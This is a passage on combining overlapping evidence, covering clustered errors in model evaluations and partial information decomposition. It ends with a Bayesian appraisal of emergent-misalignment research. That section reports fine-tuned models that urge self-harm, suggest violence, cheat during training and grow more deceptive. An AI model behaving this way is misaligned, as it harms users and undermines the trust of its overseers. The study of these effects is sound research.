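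The corrected covered area also describes the overlap without adjusting the pooled result. For two reviews that average equally precise studies, the overlap formula gives an adjustment if we count studies instead of people. If each review has ten studies and they share six, the errors in their averages have a correlation of 6/√(10 × 10), or 0.6. A simpler remedy is to use one review for each outcome. *Operative Versus Non-Operative Management for Pancreatic Trauma* did this for children's injuries, choosing the review with the most relevant studies and using the others only to check whether they agreed.

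### Related questions in language-model tests

Tests of language models often contain groups of related questions. A reading test may ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which work like robust variance estimation with questions in place of effect sizes and passages in place of studies:

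clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over ordered pairs of different questions in the same group

Here n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The square of their ratio is the design effect. The last column shows the effective number of questions, which is the number of questions divided by the design effect.

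| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE / ordinary SE | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 2,890 |

The size of the correction is hard to guess from the design of a test, since the two reading tests differ so much.

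When two models answer the same questions, the hard ones tend to lower both scores. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels this shared variation, so Miller recommends comparing the models question by question.

A mixed-effects model is an alternative to clustered standard errors. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that adding a random term for each group of questions, such as those about the same passage, can reproduce Miller's correction if questions are equally correlated in every group. If the correlation is much stronger for some passages than for others, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the mixed model only approximates it.

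Correcting for grouped observations can change which findings hold. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) analysed language models' answers to 116 survey questions for up to 2,700 biographical profiles. After clustering by both question and profile, the large effect of ideology remained, but several small effects of race and age did not.

Having few groups causes the same trouble in language model evaluations as in meta-analysis. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that clustered standard errors gave unreliable intervals on small simulated tests, and that a Bayesian model of the groups did better. The number of groups also depends on the question. A study that compares kinds of language model has to treat each model as a group, however many questions it asks. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reports that the usual minimum is about 50 groups, and that with only 11 to 20 models,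 a test that should give 5% false positives gives 8% to 12%.

### A bias that every study shares

All these methods correct the stated uncertainty, but none removes a bias common to every study. Pustejovsky and Tipton assume that each estimate is unbiased. Robust standard errors are computed from the scatter of the effects around the pooled estimate, and a common bias doesn't change that scatter.

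Suppose a treatment does nothing, but every trial overstates its effect by 0.1 because the people assessing the patients know who received it. Each trial has a standard error of 0.2, and no two trials share participants. A meta-analysis of four trials will find a significant effect about 17% of the time. With 100 trials, the pooled standard error falls to 0.02, and the meta-analysis will find a significant effect more than 99% of the time, even though the analyst has handled the dependence between sampling errors correctly. Comparing these trials with trials whose assessors did not know who received the treatment could reveal the bias, but only if such trials exist.

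## Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Sources can complement as well as repeat one another. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, give the example of an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Neither conveys the message alone, but together they convey all of it. Information theory can measure repetition and complementarity on a single scale, though researchers disagree about how to separate them.

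### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a hypothesis with probability p,

entropy = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂[1/(1 − p)]

The entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. In the five-study example, the prior of 0.2 gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

The mutual information between a report and a hypothesis, written I(E; H), is the average amount by which the report reduces this entropy. One study gives a positive report with probability 0.32, which raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.5 and the entropy to 1 bit. Otherwise it gives a negative report, which lowers the probability to 0.06 and the entropy to 0.32 bits. The average entropy after the report is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.54 bits, so the study provides 0.72 − 0.54 = 0.18 bits of information about the hypothesis.

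Mutual information averages over every result a source might give, so it describes the source, whereas the likelihood ratio describes a particular report. The positive report multiplies the odds by 4 but leaves the reader *more* uncertain than before.

### Four unknowns and three equations

In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, Williams and Beer (2010) proposed partial information decomposition, which splits the information two sources jointly provide about a hypothesis into four parts. The redundant part (R) is available from either source alone. Each source also has a unique part (U₁ and U₂), which the other lacks. The synergistic part (S) is available only from the two together.

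Ordinary information theory supplies three equations:

I(E₁; H) = R + U₁

I(E₂; H) = R + U₂

I(E₁, E₂; H) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns in general, but they sometimes can if no part can be negative. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the hypothesis is true, and two sources both report the result. Once we have the first report, the second adds nothing, so U₂ and S must be zero. By symmetry U₁ is zero too, and the whole bit is redundant.

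In the opposite case, called exclusive-or, the hypothesis is that two fair coins land differently, and each source reports a different coin. Either report alone leaves the probability of the hypothesis at 0.5, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero. The two reports together determine whether the hypothesis is true, so the whole bit is synergistic.

Now let the hypothesis be that both coins land heads, which is a logical AND. It has a probability of 1/4 and an entropy of 0.81 bits. A report of tails rules it out, and a report of heads raises its probability to 1/2, so each source carries 0.31 bits and the two together carry 0.81. These figures fit a redundancy of zero, with 0.31 bits unique to each source and 0.19 synergistic. They equally fit a redundancy of 0.31, with nothing unique and a synergy of 0.5. We need a definition of redundancy to choose between these answers, or any in between.

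### The two clues from La Jolla

The clues about the La Jolla murderer, which favour the hypothesis separately but count against it together, are almost entirely synergistic. The hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, which is an entropy of 1 bit. Learning whether the murderer is blond changes the probability to 60% or 40%, either of which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. That clue therefore provides only 0.03 bits of information, and so does the blood type.

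Together the clues carry far more:

| Murderer's traits | Probability of this finding | Probability of La Jolla | Remaining entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of the two | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.92 |

The average remaining entropy is 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.28 bits, so the two clues together carry 0.72 bits. Each clue alone carries 0.03 bits, and redundancy cannot exceed that amount. Synergy is therefore between 0.67 and 0.70 bits under any definition that doesn't allow negative parts.

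The detective found both traits, the only outcome that leaves much doubt. High synergy therefore does not mean that the reports actually received are strong evidence or that they favour the hypothesis.

### Redundancy, synergy and conditional independence

The three equations do fix the *difference* between redundancy and synergy. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives

R − S = I(E₁; H) + I(E₂; H) − I(E₁, E₂; H)

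The chain rule for mutual information says that two reports together carry what the first carries plus what the second adds once the first is known:

I(E₁, E₂; H) = I(E₁; H) + I(E₂; H | E₁)

Substituting this leaves R − S = I(E₂; H) − I(E₂; H | E₁). The chain rule also lets us work out what E₂ tells about H and E₁ together, starting with either one:

I(E₂; H) + I(E₁; E₂ | H) = I(E₁; E₂) + I(E₂; H | E₁)

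Rearranging gives the result:

R − S = I(E₁; E₂) − I(E₁; E₂ | H)

Redundancy minus synergy therefore equals the mutual information between the reports, minus the mutual information that remains between them once we know whether the hypothesis is true. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) uses the same identity in one of its proofs. If the reports are conditionally independent given the hypothesis, the second term is zero, and because mutual information is never negative, redundancy is at least as large as synergy.

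This is consistent with the rule that conditionally independent reports count in full. In the running example, a positive report from a second independent study multiplies the odds by 4 whatever the first one found. The second study still adds only 0.13 bits on average, because each study carries 0.18 bits alone and the two together carry 0.32.

The two facts are compatible because the number of bits a study provides depends on how much uncertainty remains, and the second study, though as accurate as the first, has less uncertainty to remove on average. After a positive first report, the hypothesis has probability 0.5 and the second study provides 0.28 bits. After a negative one, the hypothesis has probability 0.06 and the second study provides only 0.07 bits. The average, weighted by how often each first report occurs, is 0.13 bits.

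Some overlap is unavoidable as sources accumulate. Five such studies each carry 0.18 bits of information about the hypothesis, which sum to 0.91 bits, but the hypothesis has only 0.72 bits of uncertainty. This kind of redundancy is not a reason to discount the studies' likelihood ratios.

### Three definitions of redundancy

Williams and Beer define redundancy by asking how much each source tells about each possible answer. For every answer h, they calculate the average information each source gives when h is correct, take the smaller figure, and average over the answers:

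R = sum over h of P(h) × min over sources i of [sum over e of P(Eᵢ = e | h) log₂(P(h | Eᵢ = e) / P(h))]

The standard objection, which goes back to *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012), concerns two independent coins. Suppose the question is how both coins landed, and each source reports a different coin. The sources seem to provide entirely different information, but each gives 1 bit about every possible answer, so the formula counts 1 bit as redundant. Critics say the formula confuses providing the same amount of information with providing the same information.

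Bertschinger and colleagues start from unique information instead. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) says that someone who has unique information "must be able to prove" it, which means there must be some decision they can make better with that source than with the other. Whether such a decision exists depends only on how each source relates to the hypothesis, not on how the sources relate to each other.

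To calculate the parts, they hold each source's relation to the hypothesis fixed and consider every possible relation between the two sources. Synergy is the actual joint information minus the smallest joint information among these possibilities. In the AND example, each source reports heads one third of the time when the hypothesis is false. Suppose the sources always matched in that case, both reporting heads one third of the time and tails otherwise. Each source's relation to the hypothesis would be unchanged, but the second would be a copy of the first, so together they would carry only 0.31 bits. The synergy is therefore 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.50 bits.

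According to Liardi and colleagues, critics say that this method artificially inflates the correlation between sources and so overstates redundancy. The definition also covers only two sources, and its labels can mislead. Our two independent studies have identical error rates, so neither is more useful than the other for any decision, and neither has any unique information. The definition therefore counts all 0.18 bits in either study as redundant and the 0.13 bits that the second one adds as synergy, even though the teams may have had no contact.

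Pointwise measures work with one set of reports at a time. *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information* (2020) bases redundancy on the possibilities that both reports rule out. Redundancy is then what we would learn from being told only that at least one of the two sources gave its actual report.

The result can be negative. In the exclusive-or example, suppose both coins land tails and each of two observers sees one coin. Both observers know that at least one coin shows tails, which leaves three equally likely outcomes. The coins match in only one of them, so this shared knowledge lowers the probability of the correct answer, that they match, from 1/2 to 1/3. The same happens for every outcome, and the redundancy is log₂(2/3), or −0.58 bits. It seems strange that two sources that are uninformative individually should share any information, even a negative amount.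 Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, defend the negative value as misinformation, since anyone relying only on the shared knowledge would be misled. They accept that a measure with negative parts needs some such justification.

The last three columns of the table give the redundancy under each definition, in bits. The other parts follow from the three equations.

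| Case | Each source alone | Both together | Williams and Beer | Bertschinger and colleagues | Pointwise measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| AND | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| How did both coins land? | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| La Jolla clues | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.34 |
| Two independent studies | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

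The first two definitions differ only on the question about both coins, the only question with more than two possible answers. In the last row, the pointwise redundancy is greater than the information either study provides, so each study's unique part is −0.02.

### Three or more sources

The number of parts grows quickly with the number of sources, because information can be redundant between one source and a combination of others. There are 18 parts and seven equations for three sources, and 7,579 parts and 31 equations for five. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed measures and find no consensus on which is best.

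Part of the reason is that some of the properties people want are incompatible. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved the best-known result of this kind, and Matthias and colleagues have since shown that it needs weaker assumptions. Suppose two sources each report the flip of a different fair coin, a third reports whether the flips differ, and we want to learn all three reports. Each source carries 1 bit, but the total is only 2 bits, because any two of the reports determine the third. The sources therefore cannot each contribute a separate bit, so if no part is negative, at least one pair must share some information.

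But each pair of reports is independent, and the answer to the question is just a relabelling of what that pair says. Many researchers want two independent sources to share no information about what they both say, as in the objection to Williams and Beer's measure. If relabelling the answers makes no difference, no pair can share any information about the original question either. This is a contradiction, so one of the three requirements must be dropped. The three are compatible when there are only two sources, and the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues satisfies all of them.

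Matthias and colleagues also found a conflict that arises with just two sources. Under a chain rule for redundancy, the redundancy about a two-part question equals the redundancy about the first part plus the redundancy about the second part once the first is known. But the total can depend on which part comes first. Suppose each source reports one of two independent fair coin tosses, and the question is how the first coin landed and whether the coins differ. If we start with how the first coin landed, the second source gives no information about it, and once it is known, the first source adds nothing about whether the coins differ, so the total redundancy is zero. If we start with whether the coins differ, neither source alone gives any information, but once that is known, each source reveals how the first coin landed, so the total is 1 bit.

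The order of the parts should not matter, so a measure with no negative components cannot obey this chain rule. Liardi and colleagues independently proved a closely related result. If a hypothesis combines two claims, such as that a drug works and that it works through a particular mechanism, an analyst using such a measure cannot calculate the redundancy for each claim in turn and add the results.

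Liardi and colleagues then used an automated theorem prover to find which of 20 proposed properties can hold together. For two sources, if we keep Williams and Beer's original axioms, the known theorems rule out only the chain rule. For three or more sources, a measure can have at most 18 of the properties, and it can have 18 only if it allows negative parts. Among existing measures, the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues has the most, with 16, but the properties are not equally important, and further conflicts between them may be found.

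Other papers question whether the parts should add up to the total information at all. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two three-source systems with identical parts but different totals. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) concludes that no fixed rule for adding the parts can always recover the total, and *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) proposes a different summation rule for the three-report example. These results depend on the papers' axioms, since Williams and Beer's parts add up to the total for any number of sources. Matthias and colleagues object that parts which do not add up to the total are no longer a decomposition and should not be given names such as "redundant" and "unique".

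For someone weighing evidence, these disputes may matter less than they seem. The three-report and chain-rule examples both use questions with four possible answers, so they leave open whether a measure intended only for yes-or-no hypotheses could avoid the conflicts.

### Estimating the parts from data

To estimate the parts, an analyst needs to know how often each *combination* of reports occurs when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. As with error correlations, this takes many cases with known answers, and small samples make sources look more informative than they are. With 25 cases, two unrelated yes-or-no variables will appear to share about 0.03 bits on average, which is as much as each La Jolla clue actually carries. This error grows with the number of combinations, so it tends to be larger for joint information than for single sources, and some of it can look like synergy.

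Liardi and colleagues recommend using a measure that changes only slightly when the estimated probabilities change slightly. Five of the 19 measures fail this condition, but the three compared above satisfy it. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) extends the pointwise measure to continuous data. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure requires a search over possible relations between the sources, and *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) provides an algorithm for this search.

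A single scientific hypothesis has no such set of cases. Analysts can still assume probabilities for each combination of reports and decompose those, but the result will reflect their assumptions about how the studies are related.

### What an effective number hides

For normal signals, the decomposition adds little to the effective number of sources. Suppose two sources estimate a normally distributed quantity with variance 1, and their errors are normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ. If the effective number is n, the sources jointly carry ½ log₂(1 + n) bits about the quantity. One common measure for normal variables, which *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) includes in its comparison, sets redundancy equal to the information in the weaker source. Liardi and colleagues report that, for two sources and a single quantity, this measure agrees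 with the definitions of Williams and Beer and of Bertschinger and colleagues.

| Error correlation | Effective number | Joint information | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | 1.16 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |

Redundancy stays the same in every row. More correlated errors reduce the synergy, which here is simply whatever the second source adds.

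With yes-or-no reports, the effective number can miss most of the information. In the exclusive-or example, suppose we count heads as a vote for the hypothesis. Each source is then wrong exactly when the other coin lands heads, so the errors are uncorrelated and the formula gives an effective number of two. That suggests the sources are just two independent guesses, although together they determine whether the hypothesis is true.

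The La Jolla clues are a similar case. If we treat each trait as a vote for La Jolla, each vote is wrong 40% of the time and the errors have a correlation of 0.17, which gives an effective number of 1.7. Two independent clues of that accuracy would carry about 0.06 bits, but these two carry 0.72 bits, as much as roughly 50 independent clues.

Any single number can also obscure a mixture of redundancy and synergy. Suppose two files each name the same suspect, and each also contains half of a code that reveals the location of some evidence. Bertschinger and colleagues analyse a simple version of this case, in which the files have 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. The difference between the two is zero, as it would be for two files about unrelated matters. But an investigator who loses one file still knows the suspect's name and cannot read the code.

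## How much a group of overlapping alignment studies should count

Since 2025, AI safety researchers have published many studies of emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. Most report the effect, but many share models, training data, test questions or authors. Counting each paper as independent evidence therefore overstates the total, and the tools for dependent sources can show roughly by how much.

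### The original finding

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recount that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

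The experiment had good controls. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Among models other than GPT-4o, the effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain.

A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on both alignment with human values and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

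### Studies that extended it

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest setting that produces the effect. They trained small open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. Some 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent. Even a single rank-1 adapter, which adds very few trainable numbers to a model, could cause misalignment, though at a lower rate.

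Soligo and colleagues (2025), all four of whom also worked on Turner's paper, found a direction in the internal activity of similar models that controls misalignment. Adding it to a normal model made the model misaligned, and removing it from several differently trained models made them behave better.

Chua and colleagues (2025) found the effect in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Schreiber and Goldstein report that bad medical advice produced a rate of about 42% in Qwen3-32B but at most 9% in the smaller Qwen3-8B. Insecure code had no effect on Qwen3-32B.

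In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on code and on advice in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. For each domain, GPT-4o itself wrote 6,000 requests, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. All the datasets with wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of those with correct answers did. The researchers found the effect again when they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers instead of showing it examples.

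Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that a model learns many personas from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models, where strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

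Researchers at Anthropic reported a more natural case, in which a model became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) lists this case among the main results on the subject.

### Results that qualify it

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication attempt. They wrote 240 new test prompts, each the beginning of a sentence for the model to complete, and used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader. To measure the effect, they compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, with a rise of 13.4 percentage points on the new test. But of 12 open-weight models, only two showed the effect in both training runs. Three showed it in one run, and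 the other seven showed it in neither.

Both of the consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters. But all 12 models became misaligned on the same test after training on reckless medical advice. This result is weaker evidence of a *broad* change than it seems, because many of the test's prompts concern harm and safety, topics close to bad medical advice.

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) found that training on harmless data had an effect similar to training on insecure code. Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.5% of the time after training on accurate answers with a scatological theme. Another group had found a rate of 4.0% after training on insecure code. A low rate may therefore come from unusual training data in general rather than from anything harmful in it.

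Two OpenAI tests also limit the finding. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although they became more deceptive in other ways. GPT-4o trained on faulty answers written by people, such as wrong maths solutions, showed less than 1% misalignment once Wang and colleagues excluded incoherent models. The clear positive results in their paper come from training on faulty answers written by a language model or from rewarding wrong answers directly.

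Several groups had also reported that a little training on good examples quickly reverses the misalignment, but this claim has held up less well. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B, and 40 good examples at first seemed to reverse it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when they made the lengths similar.

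Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, from deception to advice on dangerous weapons. They excluded test items on the same subject as the training data and measured each increase in misbehaviour as a fraction of the largest possible increase. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on correct answers to the same prompts barely changed. The two most recently released models were the least affected. The effect had no clear relationship with model size, although the largest model tested had only 70 billion parameters.

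### What the studies share

The table covers eight studies that each tested whether narrow training causes broad misalignment. For each study, the last column lists the others in the table that share an author with it.

| Study | Models trained | Training data | Test questions | Grader | Shared authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and others | Insecure code | 8 selected and 48 chosen in advance | GPT-4o | Chua |
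| Turner and colleagues | Small open-weight models | Bad medical, financial and sports advice | Betley's 8 | GPT-4o, with Betley's instructions | Soligo, Chua |
| Soligo and colleagues | Similar to Turner's | Similar to Turner's | Betley's 8 | GPT-4o, with Betley's instructions | Turner |
| Chua and colleagues | Qwen3 reasoning models | Bad medical, legal and security advice | Small set of open questions | Language model, with instructions like Betley's | Betley, Turner |
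| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, o3-mini | Insecure code and wrong advice in eight domains | 44 of Betley's | GPT-4o, with a stricter rubric | None |
| Rao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Turner's financial advice | Betley's 8 | GPT-4o-mini | None |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models | Insecure code, bad medical advice | 240 new prompts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | None |
| Domingues and colleagues | Eight open-weight models | Betley's code and 12 sets from Wang and another group | 3,202 items from existing tests | Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini | None |

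Shared authors connect the first four studies. Owain Evans and Jan Betley worked on both Betley's and Chua's papers, and Mia Taylor worked on both Chua's and Turner's. But author lists can miss connections. Wang and colleagues share no author with Betley's group but thank Evans for feedback.

Papers outside these eight also use the shared measurements. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses Betley's grading instructions word for word, and *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) takes its instructions from Turner and the usual cut-offs of 30 and 50 from earlier work.

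In a Bayesian network for these studies, arrows would run from the claim to the behaviour of each trained model, and from that behaviour to the study's report. The original questions and grading style would have arrows to the first six reports in the table. Turner's data and models would have arrows to the reports by Turner, Soligo and Rao, and GPT-4o's susceptibility would have arrows to those by Betley, Wang, and Schreiber and Goldstein. All eight reports depend on automatic graders.

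The network also needs arrows from the early reports to the later ones, because later researchers knew which designs had worked. Rao and colleagues chose the financial advice because it had produced the strongest effect in Turner's experiments. Domingues and colleagues used the most blatant version of each dataset because it was the most likely to cause misalignment. These are sensible ways to study an effect, but they make another positive report more likely.

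### Which shared parts are still in doubt

Some of the overlap between these studies is no longer much of a worry. Researchers have found the effect with many training topics, several model families, adapters of different sizes and reinforcement learning, so it does not depend on a peculiarity of insecure code or GPT-4o. Training on correct answers seldom produces it, so the questions and graders do not make every fine-tuned model look misaligned.

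The automatic graders also seem to identify harmful answers correctly. Wang and colleagues read samples of high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned and confirmed that most were harmful. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which placed bad examples in the prompt instead of training on them, used human raters who did not know which condition an answer came from. After examples of bad financial advice, the human raters found misalignment in 31.3% of answers, compared with 27.5% for the automatic grader. For the sports examples, both figures were 26.3%.

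The *size* of the effect remains uncertain because graders disagree about borderline answers. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* generated 400 new answers from one of the publicly released misaligned models. A version of GPT-4o rated 9.85% of them misaligned, although the original paper had reported about 21.5% for that model. Two other graders rated 5.75% and 0.50% of the same 400 answers misaligned.

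Gupta and colleagues found that a minor detail of the scoring rule can change the measured misalignment rate. In one model trained on bad legal advice, the rate was 27% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42% if it counted as misaligned. Averaging over the grader's possible scores, instead of taking the most likely one, removed this problem. They also object that the usual grader instructions include the words "I am worried it might be harmful", which may encourage low scores.

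The direction of a result is more stable than its size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a kind of further training that reduced misalignment. Moving the cut-off from 20 to 40 changed the average reduction from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points, but at least 96% of the runs showed a reduction with either cut-off.

Domingues and colleagues varied the questions but kept the same graders. Across 104 combinations of model and dataset, the rate on Betley's eight questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with their own, much broader measure. The eight questions are therefore a reasonable guide to how much a model has changed but a poor guide to how it has changed, since models with identical rates often differed greatly in deception or discrimination. Insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the eight questions across the eight models but still increased discrimination.

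Researchers also disagree about what the change is. A fine-tuned model may have adopted a malicious persona, or it may have lost some of the restraint it learned in safety training. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* supports the second view, partly because answers from the model trained on insecure code seemed much more human than GPT-4o's usual ones. The eight studies provide much less evidence on this question than on whether harmful answers become more common.

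The choice of models is the most serious reason to doubt that the results generalise. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most of the open-weight models are small. The two newest of Domingues's eight models were the two least affected, which would happen only one time in 28 if release date made no difference. This suggests that newer models may be less affected, but nobody had predicted the pattern, and the result for Qwen3.8-27B may have another explanation. Most of its layers use an unusual design that the adapters could only partly modify, so the training may have changed the model less.

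Schreiber and Goldstein, however, found stronger effects in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment after training on code. Cleaner original training may not protect a model either. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), another group tried four mixtures of original training data, and narrow fine-tuning caused misalignment with all of them.

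### A joint weight for two claims

The studies bear differently on two claims:

- **Tested models:** in GPT-4o and several other models tested, narrow training on bad examples makes harmful answers to unrelated questions markedly more common than matched training on good examples does.
- **Advanced models:** the same training would have this effect in most of the advanced models now in use.

The calculation treats the main result of each study in the table as one positive report. No study has measured the calculation's inputs, which are all assumptions chosen to be plausible and easy to vary.

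Assume that the claim about tested models had a prior probability of 0.2, since the original result surprised most researchers. Also assume that a sound study gives a positive report with probability t = 0.9 if the claim is true and f = 0.2 if it is false. We set f this high because researchers may choose favourable designs and journals may prefer positive results. A positive report from one sound study then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

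Two shared faults are possible. With probability a = 0.1, the original questions and style of grading mistake some other change, such as strangeness or sarcasm, for misalignment, and all six studies that use them are positive regardless. With probability b = 0.01, something affects all eight studies in this way, perhaps a weakness common to all automatic graders. If the claim is true, then

P(eight positive reports) = b + (1 − b) × [a + (1 − a)t⁶] × t² = 0.474

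If the claim is false, f replaces t and the probability is 0.0140. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore about 34, which raises the probability of the claim from 0.2 to 0.89. Eight independent studies would have given a ratio of about 168,000. A ratio of 34 is equivalent to 2.3 sound, independent studies.

Most of this support depends on the two studies with new questions and new graders (Schreiber and Goldstein; Domingues and colleagues). The other six have a joint ratio of only 5.3, and adding these two raises it to 34. If all eight had used the original questions and style of grading, the ratio would have been about 4.5, the same as for one sound study.

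Suppose the claim about advanced models has a probability of 0.5 if the claim about tested models is true, and 0 if that claim is false. The prior for the claim about advanced models is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and its probability after the eight reports is 0.89 × 0.5, or about 0.45. For this claim, the reports together have a likelihood ratio of 7.3, equivalent to 1.3 independent studies.

More studies of the same models could never raise that probability above 0.5, because they would not help show whether newer models behave the same way. Similarly, some drug trials test whether a drug works but not its supposed mechanism.

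A rougher check, which does not depend on how the faults work, is to raise the ratio of 4.5 to the power of each effective number in a range. This is only an approximation for yes-or-no reports.

| Effective number of studies | Likelihood ratio | Tested models | Advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 91 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
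| 8 | 168,000 | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 |

For the claim about advanced models, only the first two rows are realistic, because the assumption of 0.5 keeps the effective number below about 1.5. For tested models, an effective number between 1.5 and 3 seems reasonable, which with eight studies corresponds to error correlations between about 0.6 and 0.2. Kohli's nine language models had an average error correlation of 0.39 on a different task, so replacing GPT-4o with Claude or Llama as the grader probably removes only part of the dependence.

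### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last two columns show how far the probability of each claim moves across the range.

| Assumed input | Main value | Range | Tested models | Advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability for tested models | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.64 to 0.97 | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Fault common to all eight studies (b) | 1% | 10% to 0.1% | 0.56 to 0.96 | 0.28 to 0.48 |
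| Fault in the original questions and grading (a) | 10% | 50% to 1% | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.42 to 0.46 |
| Chance that a sound study detects a real effect (t) | 90% | 80% to 95% | 0.80 to 0.93 | 0.40 to 0.46 |
| Chance that a sound study gives a false positive (f) | 20% | 40% to 5% | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.41 to 0.46 |
| Chance that a real effect extends to advanced models | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.18 to 0.72 |

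For tested models, the fault common to all eight studies matters most, followed by the prior. Doubts about the original eight questions matter little. Even a 50% chance that the original questions and grading are faulty leaves the probability at 0.84, because two studies did not use them. Critics would weaken the claim more by finding a fault that also affects those two studies.

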